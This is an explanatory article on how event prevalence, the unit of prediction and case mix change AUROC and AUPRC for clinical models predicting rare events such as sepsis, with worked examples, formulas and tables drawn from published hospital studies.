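# How outcome prevalence affects AUPRC and AUROC comparisons for rare clinical events

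## Measuring a model that predicts rare events

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital data, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, to calculate a score that should be higher for patients who are more likely to suffer some event. These events are often rare. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) found that 4.6% of 362,926 admissions to the Yale New Haven hospitals involved a death on the ward or a transfer from ward to intensive care. Sepsis, a life-threatening failure of organs in response to infection, is rarer in many hospitals. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found it in 3.3% of 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area.

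Researchers usually summarize the performance of a model that predicts rare events with either the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) or the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). How common the event is in the data affects the two measures differently, which makes results from different hospitals harder to compare.

### From scores to alerts

Before a model's scores can trigger alerts, someone must pick a threshold, the score at which the hospital's software raises an alert. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside Epic's patient-record software and scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, after which each health system chooses its own.

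No threshold separates patients perfectly. *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* (Pinker, 2018) describes the population as two subgroups, patients who will have the event and patients who won't, each with its own spread of scores. Where the spreads overlap, a threshold low enough to catch most of the first group also catches some of the second. Comparing alerts with outcomes puts each patient into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. True positives had an alert and the event, and false negatives had the event without an alert. False positives had an alert but no event, and true negatives had neither.

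Prevalence (π) is the share of cases in the evaluation data that are positive. Recall (R), which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of true events that the model flags. The false positive rate (F) is the share of non-events that the model flags, or one minus specificity. Precision, which medical papers mostly call positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged cases that are true events.

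A hypothetical model has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 at its threshold. Three hospitals with different event rates each use it on 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Events | Non-events | True alerts | Missed events | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 500 | 9,500 | 400 | 100 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7.5% |

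Every row uses the same model and threshold. Recall is calculated only from patients who have the event, and the false positive rate only from those who don't, so neither has to change when prevalence does. Precision is calculated from flagged patients in both groups, so it depends on prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the model flags most patients who have the event and a small fraction of those who don't, but the second group is so much larger that there are about twelve false alerts for each true one.

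Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is not useful here. At 1% prevalence, the model in the example classifies 8,990 of the 10,000 patients correctly, while a rule that never raises an alert classifies 9,900 correctly.

Figures from working hospitals are similar to the lower rows. When Tuttle and colleagues counted by hospitalization, the Epic model at a threshold of 25 had a recall of 62%, a false positive rate of 12.4%, and a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Prevalence isn't the only influence on precision. On one dataset, a difference in precision at equal recall reflects a difference between models. Edelson and colleagues compared the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system, with a machine-learning model named eCART on the same patients, at thresholds where each caught about 52% of deteriorations. The points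 system had a false positive rate of 5.5% and a precision of 9.5%, while eCART had a false positive rate of 2.8% and a precision of 17.3%.

### Two curves and their areas

All of these figures depend on the chosen threshold. To avoid tying a result to one choice, researchers lower the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plot how the figures change.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. It runs from the corner where the model flags nobody to the corner where it flags everybody. At the example's threshold, the model gives the point F = 0.1, R = 0.8 in all three hospitals. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. On this curve, the same threshold gives a different point for each hospital, all at a recall of 0.8 but with precisions of 0.67, 0.30 and 0.075.

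AUROC summarizes the whole ROC curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose a model ranks ten patients by score, and the patients ranked first and fourth have the event. Pairing each of these two patients with each of the eight others gives 16 pairs. The first-ranked patient outranks all eight patients without the event and the fourth-ranked patient outranks six, so 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.875. A model that ranks at random gets half the pairs right on average, so the chance baseline of AUROC is 0.5 whatever the prevalence.

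Readers often misinterpret AUROC. Rajkomar and colleagues (2018) reported a deep-learning model that predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.95, which press coverage presented as 0.95 out of a perfect 1.0. Responding to the model and the coverage, Pinker warned that the public takes this to mean that a patient flagged by the model has a 95% chance of dying. That chance is the model's precision, which the paper had not reported. Deaths made up only 2.3% of the data, so the precision could have been far lower than 95%.

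AUPRC has no comparably simple meaning. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) find no interpretation of it beyond an average of precision over different values of recall. Researchers often estimate it as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each event in the ranked list. In the list of ten patients, precision is 1/1 at the first event and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. This method adds up steps under the curve. Joining the points with straight lines instead would overestimate the area, as *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) points out.

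The chance baseline of AUPRC is the prevalence. A model that ranks patients at random flags a random sample of them at any threshold, so the share of events among flagged patients is about the share overall. In the three hospitals of the example, such a model would have an AUPRC of about 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. For this reason, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, want papers to state the prevalence next to the score. Their example is an average precision of 0.30, which is worse than chance where half the patients have the event but fifteen times the chance level where 2% have it.

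AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted probability changes neither. They don't measure calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities agree with observed event rates. Baygin and colleagues observe that a model can rank patients perfectly and still give a risk of 10% to patients of whom 40% go on to have the event.

### The unit of prediction

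The example counts patients, but many hospital models score the same patient repeatedly. Evaluators of these models must choose the unit of prediction, which is whether one row of the evaluation represents a patient, a hospital stay, a day or an hour.

Prevalence depends heavily on this decision. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 patients have the event, every patient stays for 50 hours, and the model makes one prediction an hour. The prevalence per stay is 5%. If we count hours instead, and treat an hour as positive when the event follows within the next six hours, then 3,000 of the 500,000 hours are positive, and the prevalence for the same patients is 0.6%.

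The same thing happens in real data. Deterioration occurred in 4.6% of the admissions that Edelson and colleagues studied, but the alert rates, recall and precision in their results imply that only about 1.1% of single observations preceded a deterioration within 24 hours. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, count by the day and put the prevalence of deterioration at 0.02 per patient-day. (The C-statistic is another name for AUROC.)

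*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the PhysioNet Challenge 2019, an open competition that produced a much-used sepsis dataset. Entrants had to make a prediction for every hour of every intensive care stay. Sepsis developed in 2,932 of the 40,336 patients whose records the organizers published, or about 7%. For *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling* (2023), researchers divided these stays into 463,693 fixed time windows, 2% of which were septic.

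Counting by sample instead of by patient can reverse which of two datasets has the higher prevalence. *Cross-hospital Sepsis Early Detection via Semi-supervised Optimal Transport with Self-paced Ensemble* (2021) uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays, and 8,270 patients from the PhysioNet data. Sepsis was slightly more common in MIMIC-III when counted by patient (23.8% against 22.1%), but about half as common when counted by six-hour sample (5.8% against 10.7%). The 22.1% is three times the share in the full published PhysioNet data because the researchers selected patients by how many values were missing from their records.

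The event rate also depends on how the event is defined. In one group of intensive care patients in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, the rate was 3.5% for death within 48 hours, 6.9% for death within seven days and 10.6% for death within 30 days.

The unit of analysis also changes the prediction task. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic model twice on the same hospitalizations. In the per-patient analysis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. In the hourly analysis, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The model had to rank whole stays in the first analysis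 but moments within stays in the second. Tuttle and colleagues also consider the per-patient AUROC biased upwards, because it relies on knowing when sepsis began and leaves out false alerts from earlier in septic patients' stays. They don't consider the hourly analysis definitive either, because its results depend on the chosen time windows.

Counting by the hour also makes a dataset look larger than it is, because hours from the same patient resemble each other. Baygin and colleagues argue that 600 recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units when the aim is to predict for new people. Similarly, a dataset with half a million rows may contain only a few hundred events.

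### Prevalence shift and case-mix shift

Prevalence varies widely between hospitals even when the event and the unit are fixed. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) covers nine intensive care databases from Europe, the United States and China. The share of samples with circulatory failure in the next eight hours ranges from 1.2% in one Chinese database to 17.8% in an American one.

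In a prevalence shift, the event becomes more or less common, but the score distributions among events and among non-events stay the same. For example, heart attacks are more common among patients with chest pain at an acute cardiac centre than at a general practitioner's. If the patients with heart attacks are similar in both places, and so are the patients without, only the prevalence differs. In a case-mix shift, the kinds of patients among the events or the non-events change, which changes the score distributions. A specialist hospital treats more patients with several risk factors for heart disease than a general practitioner does, so even its patients who never have a heart attack tend to get higher scores.

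Both settings come from *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), which uses different terms. It calls both changes shifts in case-mix and separates them by whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

The three hospitals with 10,000 patients each show a pure prevalence shift, since recall stays at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.1. Real groups of patients rarely differ in prevalence alone. Among the patients of Tuttle and colleagues, 7.0% of those over 69 had sepsis, compared with 0.7% of those under 34. Precision was lower in the older group, at 13.7% against 22.9%, although the difference in prevalence alone would have made it much higher. Older patients without sepsis are often ill in other ways, and at the same threshold the model flagged 32.2% of them, compared with 0.8% of the young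 patients without sepsis.

Suppose one paper reports an AUPRC of 0.60 from a hospital where 20% of patients have the event, and another reports 0.35 for a different model from a hospital where 5% do. The second model may well be better, because the gap between the two scores depends on prevalence, case mix and possibly the unit of prediction, as well as the quality of the models. The review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* lists the choice of performance measure among the obstacles to comparing studies, and links it to their differing sepsis prevalence. Advice on which measure to use also conflicts. Pinker recommends AUPRC for rare events, while Richardson and colleagues argue that it describes a model's performance on one dataset with a particular proportion of cases, and that AUROC is a better basis for comparison.

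## How AUPRC changes with prevalence when the model stays the same

A drop in prevalence from 20% to 5% can by itself lower a model's AUPRC from 0.60 to roughly 0.35. Calculating this effect requires no patient data. If recall and the false positive rate stay fixed at every threshold, Bayes' rule gives the precision at any prevalence, and averaging that precision over recall gives the AUPRC.

### Precision at a single threshold

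Draw one patient at random from the evaluation data. The patient has the event with probability π. The model flags a patient who has the event with probability R, and a patient who doesn't with probability F. The chance of drawing a flagged patient with the event is therefore πR, and the chance of drawing a flagged patient without it is (1 − π)F. Dividing the first chance by the sum of the two gives precision:

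precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive it in this form, and so does Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*. It becomes easier to read as odds. Dividing precision by one minus precision cancels the denominator and leaves

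precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The odds that an alert is true equal the odds of the event before the alert multiplied by R/F, which clinicians call the positive likelihood ratio. The model in the earlier example, with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, has a ratio of 8. At 20% prevalence, the odds of the event are 1 to 4, so the odds that an alert is true are 8 to 4, which is a precision of 67%. At 1% prevalence, the odds of the event are 1 to 99, so the odds that an alert is true are 8 to 99, which is a precision of 7.5%.

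The odds form separates the effect of the model from the effect of the hospital's prevalence. It also shows that most alerts will be true only when R/F is larger than the number of non-events per event. A ratio of 8 is enough when prevalence is above 11%. At 1% prevalence, the ratio must exceed 99, so a model that catches 80% of events would have to flag fewer than 0.81% of the patients without the event.

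A fall in prevalence reduces precision proportionally more when precision is already low. Halving the prevalence odds always halves the precision odds, which roughly halves precision if nearly all alerts are false but barely changes it if nearly all are true. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) tabulates precision for the same recall and false positive rate over a wider range of prevalence, from 0.889 at 50% prevalence to 0.008 at 0.1%. Precision falls by a quarter when prevalence drops from 50% to 20%, and by about nine-tenths when it drops from 1% to 0.1%.

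*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to picture this without algebra. If we rank patients by score, fix a threshold, and remove a random half of those who have the event, about the same share of the remaining events lies above the threshold. Recall therefore stays about the same, and the false positive rate doesn't change because the non-events are the same. But precision falls, because there are about half as many true alerts and just as many false ones. In the hospital with 5% prevalence, this would leave 200 true alerts and 950 false ones, and precision would drop from 30% to 17%.

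### From one threshold to the whole curve

The formula applies at every point of the precision-recall curve. Recall stays the same when prevalence changes, so raising prevalence moves each point straight up, except where F is zero and precision is already 1. The area under the curve therefore grows, unless the ranking is perfect, in which case AUPRC is 1 at every prevalence.

Anyone who has the ROC curve from one dataset can therefore calculate the precision-recall curve for another prevalence. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, remarks that this "seems not to be well known" and demonstrates it with a simple classifier. Williams tested the classifier on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, then used the results and the formula to predict the curve for a test set with one positive for every ten negatives. The curve measured on 500 positives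 and 5,000 negatives was close to the prediction, and Williams attributes the remaining differences to the smaller number of cases.

With real data, the accuracy of the calculation depends on the estimates of R and F. Brabec and colleagues prove that if the relative error in each rate is at most 20% in either direction, the possible values of precision never span more than 0.20, whatever the prevalence. That range can still be wide. For example, if the estimated precision is 0.50, the true precision could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. The false positive rate is hard to estimate precisely at high thresholds, where a test set may contain only a handful of false alerts.

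Prevalence affects the two ends of the curve differently. At the right-hand end, the model flags everybody, so precision equals the prevalence. At the left-hand end, it flags only those with the very highest scores. Sameni shows that precision there depends on how much more common those scores are among events than among non-events. If this ratio grows without limit as scores rise, the curve starts at a precision of 1 at any prevalence. If the ratio levels off, the curve starts at a lower precision, which falls as the event becomes rarer.

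Even the worst possible ranking gets some AUPRC from prevalence. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, give the example of a dataset with 100 positives and 200 negatives, on which no model can have a precision as low as 0.2 at a recall of 0.6. It would need 240 false positives, and there are only 200 negatives to flag. A model that ranks every negative above every positive has F = 1 before it finds its first event. Putting F = 1 into the formula and taking the area gives the lowest AUPRC that any model can have:

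minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

This floor is 0.005 at 1% prevalence, 0.05 at 10% and 0.31 at 50%. Boyd and colleagues point out that balancing a dataset with 1% positives by discarding negatives raises the floor by about 0.3 without changing the model. For rare events, the floor is close to half the prevalence and makes little practical difference, but it matters when one of the two datasets being compared is balanced.

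### Two models at six prevalences

To see how large the effect is for a model of ordinary quality, suppose that its false positive rate is the cube of its recall at every threshold, F = R³. It flags 12.5% of non-events when it catches half the events, and 51% when it catches 80%. Its AUROC is one minus the average of R³ as recall goes from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Write c for the number of non-events per event, (1 − π)/π. Putting F = R³ into the precision formula gives

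precision = 1 / (1 + cR²)

and the area under this curve from R = 0 to R = 1 is

AUPRC = arctan(√c) / √c

with the arctangent in radians. At 20% prevalence there are four non-events per event, so √c is 2, the arctangent of 2 is 1.107, and the AUPRC is 0.554.

A better model might have F = R⁷. It flags 0.8% of non-events when it catches half the events, and 21% when it catches 80%. Its AUROC is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Its precision is 1/(1 + cR⁶), and the area under that curve is easiest to calculate numerically.

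| Prevalence | Non-events per event (c) | AUPRC if F = R³ (AUROC 0.75) | AUPRC if F = R⁷ (AUROC 0.875) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.785 | 0.904 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.416 | 0.705 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.309 | 0.631 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.204 | 0.543 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.148 | 0.485 |

The F = R³ model has an AUPRC of 0.554 at 20% prevalence and 0.309 at 5%. Two hospitals with these prevalences would therefore get AUPRCs about 0.25 apart from the same model, even if their patients differed only in how often the event occurs. This matches the gap between 0.60 and 0.35.

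Prevalence can also hide a real difference between models. At 2% prevalence, the F = R⁷ model has an AUPRC of 0.543, slightly below the 0.554 that the F = R³ model has at 20%. A reader who saw these numbers in two papers and chose the model with the higher AUPRC would choose the worse one. At equal prevalence, the F = R⁷ model has a clearly higher AUPRC, with 0.786 versus 0.554 at 20% and 0.543 versus 0.204 at 2%.

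### Why the rate of fall depends on the ROC curve

When prevalence falls tenfold, from 20% to 2%, AUPRC falls by a factor of only 2.7 for the F = R³ model and 1.4 for the F = R⁷ model.

AUPRC falls more slowly than prevalence because these models' highest scores are far more selective than the rest. For the F = R³ model, R/F equals 1/R², which is 100 at a recall of 0.1, 4 at a recall of 0.5, and 1 when the model flags everyone. Precision is 50% where R/F equals c, which for this model is at a recall of 1/√c, and most alerts are true only below that recall. That recall is 0.5 at 20% prevalence and 0.14 at 2%, and the area shrinks roughly in proportion to it. When the event is rare, c is close to 1/π, so AUPRC falls roughly with the square root of prevalence. Halving prevalence from 2% to 1% multiplies the AUPRC by 0.72, where an exact square root would give 0.71.

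Other ROC curves give other rates. With F = R⁷, R/F equals 1/R⁶, so AUPRC falls roughly with the sixth root of prevalence, and going from 2% to 1% costs only 11%. A random ranking has F = R. Its ratio is 1 everywhere, and its AUPRC is the prevalence itself, so halving one halves the other. (Dividing AUPRC by prevalence would therefore be the right correction for a random ranking and an overcorrection for both models in the table.)

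AUPRC can fall quickly as prevalence drops even when AUROC is good. The yes-or-no rule in the earlier example flags 80% of events and 10% of non-events. If it ranks patients at random within the flagged and unflagged groups, its ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at F = 0.1, R = 0.8, and its AUROC is 0.85. Its top scores are no more selective than the rest of the flagged group. R/F is 8 at every recall up to 0.8, so once the event is rare, most alerts are false at every point on the curve.

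Normally distributed scores fall in between. Baygin and colleagues drew 100 scores for positives and 100 for negatives from two normal distributions with the same spread and means 1.5 standard deviations apart. They then used 99 copies of each negative to lower prevalence from 50% to 1%, which leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

| Scores | AUROC | AUPRC at 50% prevalence | AUPRC at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
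| F = R³ | 0.75 | 0.785 | 0.148 |
| Yes-or-no rule | 0.85 | 0.840 | 0.064 |
| Bell curves (Baygin and colleagues) | 0.866 | 0.884 | 0.354 |
| F = R⁷ | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.485 |

The last three rows have almost the same AUROC and similar AUPRCs on balanced data, but at 1% prevalence the highest of their AUPRCs is about 7.6 times the lowest. They differ in how steep the ROC curve is near its left-hand end, which AUROC barely reflects. When R/F has an upper limit, as it does for the yes-or-no rule, AUPRC falls in proportion to prevalence once the event is rare enough. The rule's AUPRC falls by nearly half, from 0.121 at 2% prevalence to 0.064 at 1%.

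Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, capture much of this in one approximation. They study tests that find events at a constant rate β among the highest-scoring patients and at a lower constant rate among everyone else. Both areas are first rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. Then

rescaled AUPRC ≈ β × rescaled AUROC

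Two tests with the same AUROC can therefore have different AUPRCs, and the test that ranks more events at the top has the higher AUPRC. Su and colleagues found that the approximation still held reasonably well for simulated bell-curve scores, which don't have this two-part form.

The original comparison was between tests on one set of patients, but the formula also shows how prevalence affects AUPRC, because β is a precision and precision depends on prevalence. The yes-or-no rule has exactly the two-part form. Its β is 0.67 at 20% prevalence and 0.14 at 2%, while its rescaled AUROC is 0.7 at both. The approximation gives AUPRCs of 0.573 and 0.116, compared with exact values of 0.599 and 0.121.

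### Both areas as averages over patients with the event

AUROC and AUPRC look like different kinds of quantity, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both as averages over the same patients. Their Theorem 1 is

AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[F(t) / P(score > t)]

In both lines, t is the score of a randomly drawn patient who has the event, and E is the average over all such draws. F(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, which is the share of patients without the event who score above t. P(score > t) is the share of all patients who score above t. McDermott and colleagues call it the firing rate because it is how often the model would raise an alert at that threshold.

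The first step of the proof is to write AUPRC and AUROC as averages over the patients with the event. As the threshold falls, recall rises by the same amount each time it passes one of these patients, so an area over recall is an average over them. AUPRC is therefore the average precision at their scores, and AUROC is one minus the average false positive rate at the same scores. The second step uses Bayes' rule again to show that one minus precision, the share of alerts that are false, equals (1 − π)F(t) divided by the firing rate.

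We can check this with the ten patients from the previous section. The two with the event rank first and fourth. None of the eight patients without the event outranks the first of these two, and two outrank the second, so the values of F are 0 and 0.25. Their average is 0.125, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. For the AUPRC, we count each patient as flagged at their own score, which makes the firing rates 0.1 and 0.4. (This choice makes no difference with continuous scores and many patients.) The ratios of F to the firing rate are 0 and 0.625, and their average is 0.3125. Multiplying by 0.8, the proportion of patients without the event, gives 0.25, so the AUPRC is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, as before.

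Prevalence does not appear in the first line of the theorem, but it appears in the second in two places. One is the factor 1 − π, which changes little between rare events, from 0.95 at 5% prevalence to 0.99 at 1%. The other is the firing rate, πR + (1 − π)F, which depends on both prevalence and the model. At the threshold with R = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the firing rate is 24% when prevalence is 20%, and 10.7% when prevalence is 1%. F divided by the firing rate is 0.42 at 20% prevalence. At 1% it is 0.93, because nearly everyone the model flags is a non-event.

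McDermott and colleagues wrote the theorem to compare models on a single dataset, where π is constant and can be set aside. In that setting, the firing rate weights false positives so that those at high scores count for more, and they derive the consequences in later theorems. When π differs between datasets, the same false positive rates from the same model get different weights.

### When two ROC curves cross

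The F = R⁷ model beats the F = R³ model in every row of the table because it flags fewer non-events at any given recall. The precision formula then gives it higher precision at that recall, for any π. One model dominates another when its ROC curve is nowhere lower and somewhere higher. In *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, a paper on weather forecasts, Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that one forecast dominates another on the ROC curve if and only if it does so on the precision-recall curve. This general result follows from a 2006 theorem by Davis and Goadrich. A model that dominates has the higher AUPRC at every prevalence, so a change in prevalence can narrow or widen its lead but can't reverse it.

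Prevalence can change which of two models has the higher AUPRC if their ROC curves cross. For example, the curves of the F = R³ model and the yes-or-no rule cross at a false positive rate of 0.044 and a recall of 0.35. The F = R³ model has fewer false positives below that recall, and the rule has fewer above it.

| Prevalence | AUPRC if F = R³ (AUROC 0.75) | AUPRC of the yes-or-no rule (AUROC 0.85) |
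|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.785 | 0.840 |
| 20% | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| 10% | 0.416 | 0.414 |
| 5% | 0.309 | 0.257 |
| 2% | 0.204 | 0.121 |
| 1% | 0.148 | 0.064 |

The rule has the higher AUPRC when the event is common, the two are level at about 10% prevalence, and the F = R³ model has the higher AUPRC when the event is rare. At 20% prevalence, the area under the F = R³ model's curve is 0.07 larger than the rule's at recalls below the crossing and 0.12 smaller above it. At 2%, it is 0.12 larger below the crossing and 0.04 smaller above it, because both precisions are so low at high recall that the areas can differ little.

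Brabec and colleagues found the same reversal with another pair of crossing curves, which AUPRC ranks in one order at a prevalence of one in ten and in the opposite order at one in a thousand. They think this will surprise people who expect the ranking to stay the same because AUPRC covers all thresholds. The F1 score, by contrast, combines precision and recall at one threshold and obviously depends on that threshold and the class ratio. They also warn that researchers could pick the class ratio that favors their own method, and they recommend plotting AUPRC against prevalence instead of reporting a single value.

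When ROC curves cross, AUROC and AUPRC can also disagree about which model is better on the same data. According to *Resolving power* (2023), AUPRC is then higher for the model that does better at low false positive rates. In the example, how much weight AUPRC gives to low false positive rates depends on prevalence. At 50% and 20% prevalence, both measures are higher for the yes-or-no rule, even though the F = R³ model does better at low false positive rates. The two measures disagree only once the event is rare.

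If one model's ROC curve lies above the other's throughout, the two models keep the same AUPRC ranking at any prevalence. Otherwise, the ranking needs to be recalculated for the new prevalence.

### What has to stay fixed

Everything so far assumes a pure prevalence shift. Brabec and colleagues make this assumption explicit by defining a family of populations that differ only in prevalence, so a model's R and F are the same in all of them. Baygin and colleagues attach the same condition to their list of which measures prevalence affects and which it doesn't, and say that the list doesn't cover other kinds of shift.

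The model must also stay the same, including how it ranks patients. For an ideal classifier, changing the prevalence in the training data does not affect this ranking. Williams points out that a probabilistic classifier's log odds for a patient are the sum of two terms, one that depends on the patient's features and one that depends only on the ratio of positives to negatives in training. Changing that ratio adds the same constant to every patient's score, so the order of patients and the ROC and precision-recall curves on the test data stay the same. In practice, a model trained on fewer events will usually learn the features less well and rank patients less accurately.

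When the assumption fails, a change in AUPRC can reflect a change in prevalence, a change in how well the model separates cases from non-cases, or both, and we can't distinguish these from AUPRC alone. Siblini and colleagues show a fraud detection system whose AUPRC declined over time while fraud became rarer. The decline might have come from the lower prevalence, or fraud might have become harder to recognize.

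The Boston sepsis figures by age group show how wrong the formula can be when R/F differs between groups. Under the odds form, the Epic model's precision among patients under 34 implies an R/F of about 42. With the same R/F, precision among patients over 69 would have been about 76%, but it was 13.7%, which implies an R/F of only about 2.

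## What AUROC holds constant across datasets and what it does not

AUROC stays the same when an event becomes rarer and nothing else changes. A model can still have very different AUROCs on two datasets, because datasets with different event rates usually also contain different kinds of patients.

### Why prevalence drops out

Recall is calculated only among patients who have the event, and the false positive rate only among patients who do not, so the ROC curve and its area stay the same if only prevalence changes.

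Counting pairs gives the same result. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with the event and 900 without, and a model has an AUROC of 0.75 on it. There are 90,000 pairs of one patient with the event and one without, and the model ranks 67,500 of them correctly. If we remove a random half of the patients with the event, the model ranks about 33,750 of the remaining 45,000 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is still about 0.75. Simulations by Richardson and colleagues confirm this.

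The expected AUROC stays constant as prevalence changes, but an estimate from few events is less certain. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The overall AUROC, based on 5,832 sepsis cases, was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.90). The AUROC at the system's smallest hospitals was also 0.89, but they had only 102 cases, so the interval was wider (0.86 to 0.92).

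### Adding patients who are easy to rank

Suppose the evaluators add 1,350 very healthy patients to the test set, all of whom score below every patient with the event. This creates 135,000 new pairs, all ranked correctly. The model now ranks 202,500 of 225,000 pairs correctly, so its AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.90, while prevalence falls from 10% to about 4.3%.

AUPRC doesn't change, because it averages precision over thresholds set at the scores of the patients with the event, and none of the new patients scores high enough to trigger an alert at any of those thresholds. For the F = R³ model from earlier, AUPRC is 0.416 at 10% prevalence and stays at 0.416 after the change. At the threshold that catches 80 of the 100 events, for example, there are 461 false alerts both before and after, and precision is 15% both times. The false positive rate falls from 51% to 20% only because we now divide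 the same 461 false alerts by 2,250 patients without the event instead of 900.

The result would be different if the 1,350 new patients resembled the original 900, which would be a pure prevalence shift.

| Test set | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 events, 900 non-events | 10% | 0.75 | 0.416 |
| Plus 1,350 very healthy patients | 4.3% | 0.90 | 0.416 |
| Plus 1,350 patients like the original 900 | 4.3% | 0.75 | 0.287 |

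The last two test sets have the same prevalence but differ on both measures, so prevalence alone is not enough to interpret either one. Adjusting AUPRC for prevalence would raise it above 0.416 in the second row, even though the model produces exactly the same alerts there as in the first.

The model does rank 90% of the pairs correctly, as its AUROC of 0.90 indicates, but 60% of the pairs now include one of the very healthy patients. If adding these easy-to-rank patients multiplies the number of non-events by some factor, the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls by the same factor. Here the factor is 2.5, so the share falls from 0.25 to 0.10. With 21,600 very healthy patients instead of 1,350, the AUROC would be 0.99.

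The hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied show nearly the same pattern. The patient went home from the emergency department in 68% of visits, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis.

| Visits | Prevalence of sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted through the emergency department | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| All visits | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |

The match with the example isn't exact, because the full group also includes patients who came into hospital by other routes, and a few of those who went home did have sepsis. But someone who saw only the AUROCs might think they came from two models of very different quality. For patients admitted through the emergency department, a threshold of 18 best balanced recall and false positives. It caught 69% of sepsis cases, and the published counts imply a false positive rate of about 32%. Across all visits, the best-balanced threshold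 was 9, which caught 82% of cases with a false positive rate of 19%.

### From intensive care to the whole hospital

Widening a study from intensive care to all admissions adds patients both with and without the event. The AUROC of the combined group is an average over four kinds of pairs, because the patient with the event and the patient without it can each come from intensive care or from the added admissions.

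Suppose intensive care has 100 patients with the event and 900 without, and the wards have 100 with it and 8,100 without. The model has an AUROC of 0.75 in both settings. Intensive care patients generally score higher, enough that those without the event score about as high as ward patients with it. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the model ranks the pairs as follows.

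| Patient with the event | Patient without the event | Share of all pairs | Share in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Intensive care | 5% | 75% |
| Intensive care | Ward | 45% | 91% |
| Ward | Intensive care | 5% | 50% |
| Ward | Ward | 45% | 75% |

On average, the model ranks 81% of pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.81 for the whole hospital, but it is no higher than 0.75 within any one unit. The increase comes from pairs of an intensive care patient who has the event and a ward patient who doesn't. Ranking these pairs correctly mostly requires identifying which patient is in intensive care, which the staff already know.

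AUROC tends to be lower where patients are sicker. When Dutta and colleagues evaluated predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute this to a narrower range of risk, since many intensive care patients have abnormal vital signs or failing organs whether or not they are developing sepsis. AUROC also differed by urgency at arrival. It was 0.95 among the less urgent cases, of which 0.1% had sepsis, and 0.74 among patients who needed immediate attention, of whom 18.2% had sepsis. AUPRC was higher in the more urgent group, at 0.34 compared with 0.04.

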